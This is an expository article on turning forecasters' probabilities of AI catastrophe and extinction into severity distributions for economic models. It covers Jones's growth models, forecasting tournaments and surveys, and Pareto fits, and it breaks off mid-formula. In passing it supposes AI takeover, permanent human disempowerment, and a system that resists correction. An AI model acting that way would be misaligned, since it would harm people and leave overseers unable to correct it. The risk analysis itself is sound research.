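# Calibrating AI catastrophe severity distributions from elicited forecasts

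## Severity distributions and the single extinction term in economic models of AI

Economists who model advanced artificial intelligence (AI) weigh faster growth against the chance that the technology kills a great many people. Several of them represent that danger with a single number, the probability of human extinction. A severity distribution gives more information because it assigns probabilities to catastrophes of every severity, meaning the share of humanity they kill, from a small part to everyone.

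Calibrating a model means choosing its numbers to agree with evidence. For floods or epidemics, the evidence is a record of past events. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so modellers use forecasts, which are probabilities that people state when a researcher asks for them. Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys typically ask for the probability that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity and the probability that it causes extinction. Deriving a full severity distribution from those two answers requires several further assumptions, some of which matter as much as the answers.

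### A growth model with one way to die

Charles I. Jones, an economist at Stanford, offers the simplest model of the trade-off. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks under what conditions society should continue or stop rapid progress in AI. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), sets out two models, and both treat death as all-or-nothing.

In the simpler model, society decides for how many years, T, to run an AI that raises consumption per person at a rate g. Each year of use carries a probability δ of ending the world. Humanity therefore survives with probability e^(−δT), and if it survives, people consume c = c₀e^(gT) for ever after. One more year of running the AI is worthwhile as long as

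δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, expressed in multiples of a year's consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life from another year's use and the right side is the extra growth. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth some $250,000 there and consumption per person is about $40,000. As people grow richer, v rises: additional goods matter less to them, and staying alive to enjoy the goods they have matters more. The best policy is to run the AI until v reaches g/δ and then switch it off.

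Suppose that g is 10% and the annual extinction risk, δ, is 1%, so that the AI should run until v reaches 10. The rise in consumption needed to lift v from 6 to 10 depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its worth. At γ = 1 consumption must rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a cumulative extinction risk of one in three. At γ = 2 it must rise by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a cumulative risk of 4%. If δ is 2%, the target value of v falls to 5, which Americans have already passed, so the best policy for either value of γ is never to switch the AI on. Jones writes that his 1% and 2% values for δ "are completely made up".

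The richer model avoids choosing δ. Adopting AI now raises growth permanently, may also lower ordinary mortality, and carries a single risk, realised at once: with probability δ, every human dies. If U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is total welfare with AI when all goes well, a planner who maximises expected welfare adopts AI as long as U₀ < (1 − δ)U₁. The highest risk the planner will accept is therefore

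δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

With γ = 2, ordinary growth of 2% a year, AI growth of 10%, mortality of 1% a year and a discount rate, net of births, of 1%, Jones's formula gives a U₀ of 325 and a U₁ of about 342, in years of present consumption per person, so the cutoff is 4.9%. Infinite consumption on the day of adoption would raise U₁ only to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1%, because utility from consumption has an upper limit when γ is above 1. Longer life has no such limit in the model. If AI also halves mortality, U₁ rises to about 458 and the cutoff to 29%. With γ = 3 and no improvement in mortality, 10% growth justifies a risk of no more than 1.9%.

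To determine which side of the cutoff the world is on, one still needs a probability from outside the model. It must be a probability of extinction, because in the model either everyone lives or everyone dies. The model has no term for the chance of a disaster that kills a fifth of humanity.

Later work has mostly kept this feature. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the single risk into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task (p₁); that it takes over the main decisions (p₂); that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the outset (p₃); and that goals which were sound at first go wrong later and the system resists correction (p₄). The probability of doom is then p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. This allows for doom that arrives late, which Jones's one-off risk does not. But every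 branch ends either in doom, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, or in a world with no existential risk from AI. They say they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, which would probably cause many of the partial disasters. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) also keeps a single extinction risk, with a baseline of 1%.

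### Measuring the size of a catastrophe

The natural measure of a deadly disaster's severity is the share of the pre-event population it kills, from 0 to 1. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people, a share just under 0.001. Most calibrations start from tournament data in which a catastrophe is an event where more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. Extinction is defined as a fall in population below 5,000. With 5,000 survivors, the share killed is so close to 1 that the difference does not matter for the arithmetic.

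These thresholds are conventions, and other writers use different ones. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the literature, cites one definition of a global catastrophe that starts at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that starts at the deaths of 10% of the world's population. The second death threshold is about eighty times the first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also uses about 10% of the global population, but it counts people affected, for example by mass unemployment or a crippled financial system, and not only people killed. A forecaster's probability of "catastrophe" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the forecaster had in mind.

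Counting deaths also leaves out some of the outcomes people fear from AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists permanent human disempowerment as a separate outcome from literal extinction, and if people lived on without any say over their future, the share killed would be zero. The share killed is still a practical measure because forecasters have answered questions about it and economists know how to price it.

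An exceedance probability is the probability of an event at least as severe as a given threshold, such as the probability that AI kills 10% of humanity or more. Any event that kills at least 50% also kills at least 10%, so exceedance probabilities can only fall or stay level as the threshold rises. Plotting them against the threshold gives a curve that contains the same information as the severity distribution.

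A point mass is a positive probability placed on one exact outcome. It would be odd to place one on most severities, such as the loss of exactly 37.2% of humanity. Extinction is different because no outcome is more severe and many paths could lead to it. A severity distribution for AI may therefore combine a smooth curve over partial catastrophes with a point mass at 1, which represents extinction. Jones's models include only the point mass.

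The expected share killed is the average share killed over all outcomes, weighted by probability, including the outcomes in which nobody dies. If S is the share killed, the average equals the area under the exceedance curve:

E[S] = ∫₀¹ P(S ≥ s) ds

This average shows why one headline probability is not enough. A 1% chance of losing 10% of humanity and a 1% chance of losing everyone are both "a 1% chance of catastrophe", but the expected share killed is 0.1% in the first case and 1% in the second. In a population of 8 billion, that is 8 million expected deaths compared with 80 million.

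Adding the probability of extinction helps, but it does not settle the matter. All four invented cases below have a 2% chance of catastrophe.

| What happens in a catastrophe | Probability of extinction | Expected share killed | Expected deaths, of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every catastrophe kills 15% | 0% | 0.30% | 24 million |
| A quarter end in extinction, the rest kill 15% | 0.5% | 0.73% | 58 million |
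| A quarter end in extinction, the rest kill 90% | 0.5% | 1.85% | 148 million |
| Every catastrophe ends in extinction | 2% | 2.00% | 160 million |

The two middle rows have the same probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, but their expected deaths differ by a factor of two and a half. The whole difference comes from how they distribute probability across death tolls between the two thresholds.

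The difference can reverse a decision in Jones's own model. Total welfare is proportional to the initial population, so a one-off disaster that kills a share s of people lowers welfare by the same share, provided that the survivors keep growing richer at the same rate. In the term (1 − δ), δ then becomes the expected share killed, and the cutoff δ* applies to that expected share. With γ = 3 the cutoff is 1.9%, so the planner would adopt AI in the first three rows of the table, though only narrowly in the third, and refuse it in the fourth, even though the headline probability is 2% in all four.

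Jones notes this equivalence at the end of his paper. In his model, losing 10% of the population for certain is as bad as a 10% chance of extinction, because every individual faces a 10% chance of death either way. He adds that many people feel the two should not count alike, and that a model that reflected this feeling could set lower cutoffs. The proviso about the survivors is also weak. A world that had just lost half its people would hardly keep growing at 10% a year, so partial catastrophes may do more harm than their deaths alone suggest. Both objections are reasons to know how the probability divides between partial disasters and extinction.

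### Why forecasts stand in for data

An insurer can estimate a severity distribution for storms by fitting a curve to past losses. For AI, *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions a public database with over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, but none comes close to the scale of the catastrophes at issue. The mechanisms that worry forecasters, such as a takeover by systems more capable than people, have never operated. Extending a curve from these incidents to the death of a tenth of humanity would assume that small and large disasters come from the same process, which is in doubt. Growiec and Prettner write that calibration has no historical precedents "or even close analogies to draw inference from".

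That leaves elicitation, which means asking people for probabilities under a set procedure, sometimes with prizes for accuracy or persuasive arguments. For AI, researchers rely mainly on superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in short-range forecasting tournaments, and domain experts, who work on the hazard in question or in a closely related field. They usually report each group's median because a few extreme answers hardly move it. The largest such exercise was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes together, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

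Forecasts of this kind are poor evidence by an insurer's standards. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls the field "an extreme-stakes domain with slow accuracy feedback", and the feedback may never come. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on the 2022 results, discusses whether a group that put extinction by AI at 3% or one that put it at 0.4% would have been right if humanity reached 2100 unharmed. Survival would favour the second group by odds of only 1.03 to 1, since the first gave it a probability of 97% and the second 99.6%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side. It also acknowledges limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare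 or unprecedented events.

Accuracy on short-range questions is a partial check on forecasters' long-range estimates. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the same participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall, both did much better than educated members of the public, and both underestimated progress in AI. These results give a modeller some reason to prefer both groups' judgement to a layman's, but not to prefer one group to the other. They are little evidence of how accurate either group is about probabilities of a fraction of a percent over many decades.

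Modellers still have a reason to use elicited forecasts, because they cannot leave the probability out. If they reject the forecasts, they must invent a probability, as Jones did with his 1% and 2%, or guess its components. Growiec and Prettner found no expert estimates for the four links in their chain, so they chose values that reproduce well-known public figures for the probability of doom. Setting all four at 0.5 gives 19%, and setting them at 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 gives 20%. The totals are almost the same, but transformative AI has a 50% chance in the first case and is certain in the second, and Growiec and Prettner stress that such scenarios differ in growth and welfare. An elicited forecast at least has a stated question, a date and a group of respondents, so other people can criticise it or repeat the question.

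Forecasters supply one or two exceedance probabilities, usually at a share killed of 10% and at extinction, but an economic model with partial catastrophes requires the whole curve. The forecasts do limit the expected share killed. If the probability of catastrophe is 2%, including a 0.5% probability of extinction, catastrophes contribute at least 0.65%, the figure if every partial catastrophe kills exactly 10%, and no more than 2%. Within that range, the result depends on the curve that the modeller draws between the two points. Events that kill fewer than 10% add to the expected share killed, and neither forecast usefully limits their contribution.

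## What forecasters have been asked about AI catastrophes, and their answers

Public argument about AI risk relies largely on "P(doom)", the probability of doom, which people give without saying what would count as doom or by when. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". To use a forecast, one needs to know how many deaths the question required, by what date, what part AI had to play in them, and what assumptions came with the question. It also matters who answered, since on identical questions in 2022, AI experts' median forecasts for 2100 were five to eight times those of superforecasters.

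### The 2022 tournament

The fullest evidence still comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. It drew 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields that bear on existential risk, for a total of 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two group sizes, but her table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) also counts 89 superforecasters, but it attributes the superforecasters' medians of 2.1% and 0.38% to both groups and omits the experts' much higher figures.

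Participants revised their forecasts and written reasons over four stages, in discussion with a team. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and prizes for good reasons. Participants were asked whether AI would cause a catastrophe and whether it would cause extinction by each of three deadlines, using the 10% and 5,000 thresholds given earlier. The medians are below, where "experts" means only the tournament's AI specialists.

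| Event caused by AI | Group (number answering) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would cause a catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI. But they put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at only 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI. A severity distribution based on nuclear war would therefore fit their view of AI badly.

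The teams' written reasons help explain why they gave extinction a much lower probability than catastrophe. Several forecasters argued that killing all but 5,000 people is extraordinarily hard. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted peoples, perhaps ten thousand in all, do not rely on the rest of civilisation. Others replied that an AI could kill people without hunting them down, for example as a side effect of lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal corroding. The cutoff of 5,000 matters a great deal because a forecaster who expects a few remote communities to survive almost anything will give extinction a probability near zero, even if the rest of the forecast is grim.

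The organisers could not wait decades to reward accuracy on questions about dates after 2030, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts and score higher for predicting them well. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave medians of 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction by 2100. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 3% and 0.24%. If skill at this task carries over to forecasting the distant future, the headline extinction figures are too high by a factor of four for superforecasters and twelve for experts. Hadshar doubts that anyone can yet say whether the skill carries over. She also points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and that they are a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time comparing forecasts.

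A survey after the tournament tested how far the answers depended on expectations about AI progress. It asked forecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has an equally profound effect, arrives by 2070. Under this assumption, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among experts. If AI could cause extinction only after such a breakthrough, these figures would imply that superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a chance of a little over one in five, and experts one in three. Medians do not combine exactly in this way, but the calculation suggests that the superforecasters' estimates were low largely because they expected AI to develop slowly.

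That expectation is dated, because participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The evidence for rapid progress that one team discussed was GPT-3's ability to do simple sums. The way experts were selected may have pushed their answers the other way, since 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

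### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a monthly forecasting survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophe, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises the results.

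One low-threshold question asked for the probability that an AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Either can cause $100 billion in damage without killing anyone, so a modeller who wants a curve over deaths cannot use the 62% as the probability of an event with at least 50 deaths.

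The wave also included a question about a catastrophe directly caused by AI, with the same death toll and five-year window as in the tournament. Respondents answered it under scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives expert figures from the same wave without naming a scenario.

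| Expert median, AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No scenario named | 0.3% | 2% | not quoted |

The institute describes rapid progress as raising the risk roughly fivefold. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, the general figures would imply a weight on rapid progress of about 24% for 2030 and 25% for 2050. These weights may agree by luck, because the median of many people's weighted averages need not equal the weighted average of their medians. But the figures are at least consistent with one another, and a model with rapid AI-driven growth should not use the general figure. Jones's scenario of 10% annual growth is closer to the rapid scenario, where the risk by 2050 is two and a half times the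 general figure.

Pessimists and optimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller warning events to prompt protective rules first. If the world reacts to early disasters this way, the severity distribution would have many small disasters and few very large ones.

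Respondents also forecast catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert put this at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI. The institute calculated AI's share of the total for each person and then took the median, which was about two-thirds under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Unlike dividing one median by the other, this method keeps each person's two answers paired.

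The published highlights of the wave contain no extinction forecast and list no question about extinction among the topics covered. The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, turned to the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* has no catastrophe or extinction question either, but it does give forecasts of the benefits in Jones's trade-off. Under rapid progress, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more, and expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, ten years more than under slow progress.

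The panel's published results give a modeller only one point on the severity curve, at 10% of people killed. The 2022 tournament's experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, and the panel's experts put it at 2% in 2026. These results don't establish that experts grew less worried as AI improved, because the figures come from different groups. The 2022 figure is the median of 30 AI specialists who took part in a tournament about existential risk, while the 2026 figure comes from a far larger panel that the institute assembled to forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and impact.

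Forecasts now come from language models as well as human panels. In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which several leading models search for evidence and submit probabilities every week. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (2026), the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy on its benchmark of forecasting questions, and they can answer for many dates and thresholds without fatigue. Harford reports that the thresholds run from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the loss of 10% of the world's population. The models gave AI less than a 0.5% chance of causing a loss of 10% of the population by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 they gave 8.5%, more than double the superforecasters' 3.85% in 2022. Harford considers the lower thresholds useful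 because people can observe smaller losses, which may reveal something about larger ones.

### Surveys of researchers and open platforms

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its samples are far larger than the tournament's, with 2,778 respondents in 2023, but its respondents spent minutes on questions that tournament participants argued over for months. The central outcome is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, the median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause this was 5%, both with no deadline and with a limit of a hundred years. The surveyors asked other respondents how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

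The second version should have drawn the lower probability, not the higher, because every case in which people lose control of advanced AI is also a case of AI advances causing the outcome. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted himself, but the result suggests that describing a vivid mechanism in the question can double the median answer. Another weakness is that only about 17% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2022 replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

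The larger obstacle to building a severity distribution is that the outcome forecasters were asked about combines extinction, where the share killed is 1, with disempowerment, where the share killed may be 0. We cannot tell from a 5% answer how much of it belongs to each. Entering the 5% as a point mass at extinction assumes that respondents gave no weight to disempowerment without mass death.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can sign up and forecast, asks users whether a global catastrophe will happen by 2100, whether AI will be the cause if one does, and how far an AI catastrophe will reduce the population. On the second question, users at one point gave AI a 34% share and nuclear war 30%. Multiplying the probabilities from all three questions gives unconditional forecasts for two thresholds. At the time of Hadshar's post, these were 3.99% that an "artificial intelligence failure-mode"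 reduces the human population by more than 10%, and 1.9% that one reduces it by more than 95%. In October 2024 a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) cited Metaculus at 5% for the 10% threshold.

A 95% loss of today's population would leave about 400 million people alive, far above the tournament's extinction cutoff of 5,000. Metaculus's 1.9% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are therefore probabilities of different levels of loss, even though Hadshar's table lists both under extinction risk. The lower thresholds also differ slightly, since Metaculus users forecast a fall in population and tournament participants forecast deaths. In a sudden disaster the two would be equal. If the deaths were spread over five years while births continued at today's rate, AI would have to kill about 14% of people to shrink the population by 10%.

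How a question words the cause of a disaster can affect forecasts more than the death toll it specifies. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, covers questions from several forecasting platforms in order of disaster size. One question with a threshold of a million deaths drew a higher probability than another with a threshold of a hundred thousand, which would be incoherent if the questions differed only in their threshold. The essay attributes the reversal to other differences in the wording, and suggests that forecasters think misuse or economic damage is likely but do not expect AI to kill so many people directly.

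### Existential catastrophe as a different event

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposed views work together to find the reasons for their dispute. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 participants. The concerned side, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so neither number represents experts or superforecasters in general. The sceptics' figure is lower than the 0.38% that the tournament's superforecasters gave for extinction, even though existential catastrophe includes more outcomes.

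The collaboration defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, starting before 2100, either world output stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars (about 1% of its actual 2022 level) or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years. A disaster that permanently reduced humanity to half a million people would meet this definition, but the tournament would classify it as a catastrophe rather than extinction. The collaboration's definition excludes a world in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines. One critic who takes AI takeover seriously said the definition captured only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from AI, because he sees no reason for the economy or the population to fall so far in a typical takeover.

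The organisers originally wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They dropped it because they could not write satisfactory criteria for outcomes such as an unrecoverable dystopia, and their concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger. The two sides' forecasts were much closer on questions about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about the timing and severity of the harm.

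The same institute uses "existential catastrophe" to mean different things in different projects. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, describes both of its outcomes as types of existential catastrophe, including the one in which 90% of humanity may survive. Comparing the 2022 figures under that name with the 20% and 0.12% would therefore mean comparing three different events.

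### The questions side by side

Older estimates add to the confusion. Hadshar lists the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about 14% beside the tournament's catastrophe figures. It is the product of four probabilities in his argument (65%, 80%, 40% and 65%), and it is the probability that AI systems seek power in unintended ways with a high impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage, which need not involve any deaths. His 5% for existential catastrophe by 2070 likewise refers to the loss of humanity's potential rather than to deaths. Hadshar also lists a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median was 5% for superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100 and also 5% for its causing extinction. Taken literally, these medians leave no chance that AI kills a billion people without killing everyone.

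The table compares the main sources.

| Source | Threshold | Deadline | Part AI must play | Assumptions | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Over 10% of humans die within five years; separately, fewer than 5,000 remain | 2030, 2050, 2100 | AI causes it | None | 88 superforecasters, about 30 AI experts |
| LEAP Wave 9, catastrophe | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | AI directly causes it | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 | Experts, superforecasters, public |
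| LEAP Wave 9, harm event | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | AI drives the event | None stated | Experts, superforecasters, public |
| AIRO, 2026 | Several, up to the loss of 10% of the population | Several, including 2030 and 2050 | AI causes the disaster | None, or faster or slower progress | Language models |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None, or 100 years | AI advances, or loss of human control | None | AI researchers, split between versions |
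| Metaculus | Population falls by over 10%; by over 95% | 2100 | An AI failure-mode | Chain of conditional questions | Any registered user |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | AI causes it | None | 22 people with opposed views |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | One billion deaths; extinction | 2100 | Superintelligent AI kills | None | Conference participants |

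How a question defines AI's role matters as much as its threshold. Suppose a terrorist group uses a language model to design a pathogen that kills a billion people. Under the tournament's wording, a forecaster could reasonably say that AI caused the deaths. It is less clear that AI directly caused them, and they may not count as an AI failure-mode at all, since the software did what its users wanted. Some LEAP respondents argued that AI is becoming involved in nearly every route to catastrophe. In Jones's model, the relevant risk is all the extra danger that comes with adopting AI, so a question that defines AI's role narrowly will tend to understate it. The any-cause question will tend to overstate it, because it includes dangers that would exist without AI. Read literally, it also counts ordinary deaths, and nearly 4% of people die in any five years.

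Few of these sources report the same people's exceedance probabilities at two death tolls, as required in the previous section. The tournament does, for three deadlines and two groups, with the same wording about the cause at both thresholds. The institute took each median separately, though, so the superforecaster with the median forecast for catastrophe may not be the one with the median forecast for extinction. The same people also answered at both thresholds in the 2008 survey, but it is old and its two estimates are equal. Metaculus has questions at two thresholds, but its users choose which to answer, so the two forecasts may come from different people. In LEAP's ninth wave, the same panel answered at two levels of harm, but the lower level mixes deaths with financial damage. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, has the same drawback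 because its threshold is a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

A modeller who wants catastrophe and extinction probabilities from the same respondents must therefore use answers from October 2022. The alternative is to combine a 2026 catastrophe figure with an extinction figure from other people, who were asked about a different deadline or a different role for AI. The extinction share would then reflect those differences as well as the respondents' beliefs.

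## From two probabilities to a curve

Let c be the probability that AI causes a catastrophe and e the probability that it causes extinction. The tournament's median forecasts for 2100 are c = 2.13% and e = 0.38% among superforecasters, and c = 12% and e = 3% among AI experts. Some implications of these pairs for the expected share killed do not depend on the curve a modeller draws between the two points.

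### Limits that hold for any curve

A partial catastrophe, one that stops short of extinction, has probability c − e. If partial catastrophes kill a share m on average, catastrophes of every size together contribute

e + m(c − e)

to the expected share killed. Since m must lie between 0.1 and 1, the contribution lies between 0.1(c − e) + e and c. For the superforecasters that is 0.56% to 2.13%, or 44 million to 170 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. For the experts it is 3.9% to 12%, or 312 million to 960 million.

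The two groups' ranges for the expected share of humanity killed do not overlap. Even if every partial catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the experts' figure would exceed the superforecasters' maximum. No choice of curve can therefore reconcile the groups, so a modeller has to decide whom to believe before choosing a shape. Within one group, fitting a curve amounts to choosing m, the average share killed in a partial catastrophe. Each extra ten percentage points on m adds 0.175 points to the superforecasters' expected share killed and 0.9 points to the experts'.

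Neither forecast usefully limits events below the 10% threshold, which could add as much as 9.8 percentage points to the superforecasters' figure, several times more than all the catastrophes combined. Nobody expects a number near that maximum, but the tournament's two questions do not rule it out.

### A Pareto curve on the share killed

The usual choice for filling the gap is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law. As Barro and Jin (2011), in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, recount, Vilfredo Pareto noticed in 1897 that if one plots the number of incomes above a given level against that level, with both on logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line. In a Pareto distribution the same holds for probabilities. Above some starting size x₀,

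P(X ≥ x) = P(X ≥ x₀) × (x/x₀)^(−α)

where α is the tail index, the slope of the line with its sign reversed. Multiplying the size by ten divides the probability by 10^α. With an index of 1, an event ten times as large is ten times as rare. With a lower index it is less rare than that.

The curve has two unknowns, a height and a slope, so two forecasts fix it exactly. On the share killed, S, the starting size is 0.1 and the height there is c. At S = 1 the curve must have fallen to e, which is ten times further along the scale, so e = c × 10^(−α), and therefore

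α = log₁₀(c/e)

The superforecasters' probability of catastrophe is 5.6 times their probability of extinction, which gives an index of 0.75. For the experts, the ratio is four, which gives an index of 0.60. Each time the death toll doubles, the probability falls to 60% of its previous value on the superforecasters' curve and to 66% on the experts'.

The share killed cannot exceed 1, but a Pareto distribution has no upper limit. The fitted curve passes through e at S = 1 and continues beyond it, so it assigns a probability of 0.38% to events that kill more than everyone. This matters because the fitted index is below 1, and the average of a Pareto distribution is finite only if the index is above 1. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, state this condition in terms of 1/α. When the index is below 1, events ten times as large are less than ten times as rare, so each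 tenfold step up in size adds more to the average than the step before, and the sum grows without limit. Without a cutoff, the superforecasters' curve would imply an infinite expected share killed, although their own forecasts imply that catastrophes contribute at most 2.13%.

The remedy is to cut the curve off at 100% and move all the probability beyond that point onto 100% itself. The amount moved is exactly e, so the result is a point mass at extinction equal to the forecasters' probability, and a smooth curve over partial catastrophes. Deleting the excess and scaling up what remains would leave no probability on extinction, which would contradict one of the two forecasts.

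Cirillo and Taleb had the same difficulty with their data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC. The distribution they fitted to outbreaks with more than about 200,000 deaths has an infinite average if deaths have no upper limit. After they accounted for the limit set by the world's population, the average came to 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record.

In the tournament data, the index is below 1 when the extinction share is above one in ten, because the catastrophe threshold is a tenth of the maximum. The superforecasters' forecasts for all causes together, 9.05% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, put the index just below 1, at 0.96. If the extinction share were below one in ten, the uncut curve would have a finite average but would still include impossible events, so the cut makes sense either way.

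With the cut in place, catastrophes contribute

0.1c + (e − 0.1c)/(1 − α)

to the expected share killed. That comes to 0.88% for the superforecasters and 5.7% for the experts. The average partial catastrophe, m, kills 28% of humanity on the superforecasters' curve and 30% on the experts'.

Extending the curve to events that kill less than 10% of people gives results that neither group forecast. The superforecasters' curve reaches a probability of 100% at a share killed of 0.058%, which would make AI certain to kill at least 4.7 million people by 2100. The experts' curve would make it certain to kill at least 24 million. A modeller who wants a term for smaller events needs other evidence for it.

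### The survivor ratio and Grilo's fit

Another way to deal with the upper limit is to measure severity on a scale without one. The survivor ratio, R, is the population before the event divided by the population after it, so R = 1/(1 − S). R is 1.11 when a tenth of humanity dies, 2 when half does, 10 when 90% does and 100 when 99% does. It grows without limit as the number of survivors approaches zero.

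Economists have used this scale for other losses. Barro and Jin studied 99 falls in consumption and 157 falls in output of about 10% or more, in up to 36 countries. They converted each proportional loss b into 1/(1 − b) before fitting a Pareto curve. They point out that the converted loss goes to infinity as b approaches 1, which suits a distribution with no upper limit. The scale also suited their aim of explaining why shares earn so much more than safe assets. The formula for that premium contains powers of 1/(1 − b), because an extra dollar is worth much more to people who have just lost most of their income.

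Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risk, used the scale for deaths and fitted it to the tournament's forecasts for all causes. He first converts the catastrophe threshold, a loss of 10%, into a ratio of 1.11. For extinction he needs a population from which to fall, and takes the 10.1 billion projected for 2061, the middle of the period from 2023 to 2100. Dividing by the 5,000 survivors in the tournament's definition gives a ratio of 2.02 million. The tail index is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the two thresholds:

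α = ln(c/e) / ln(2,020,000/1.11)

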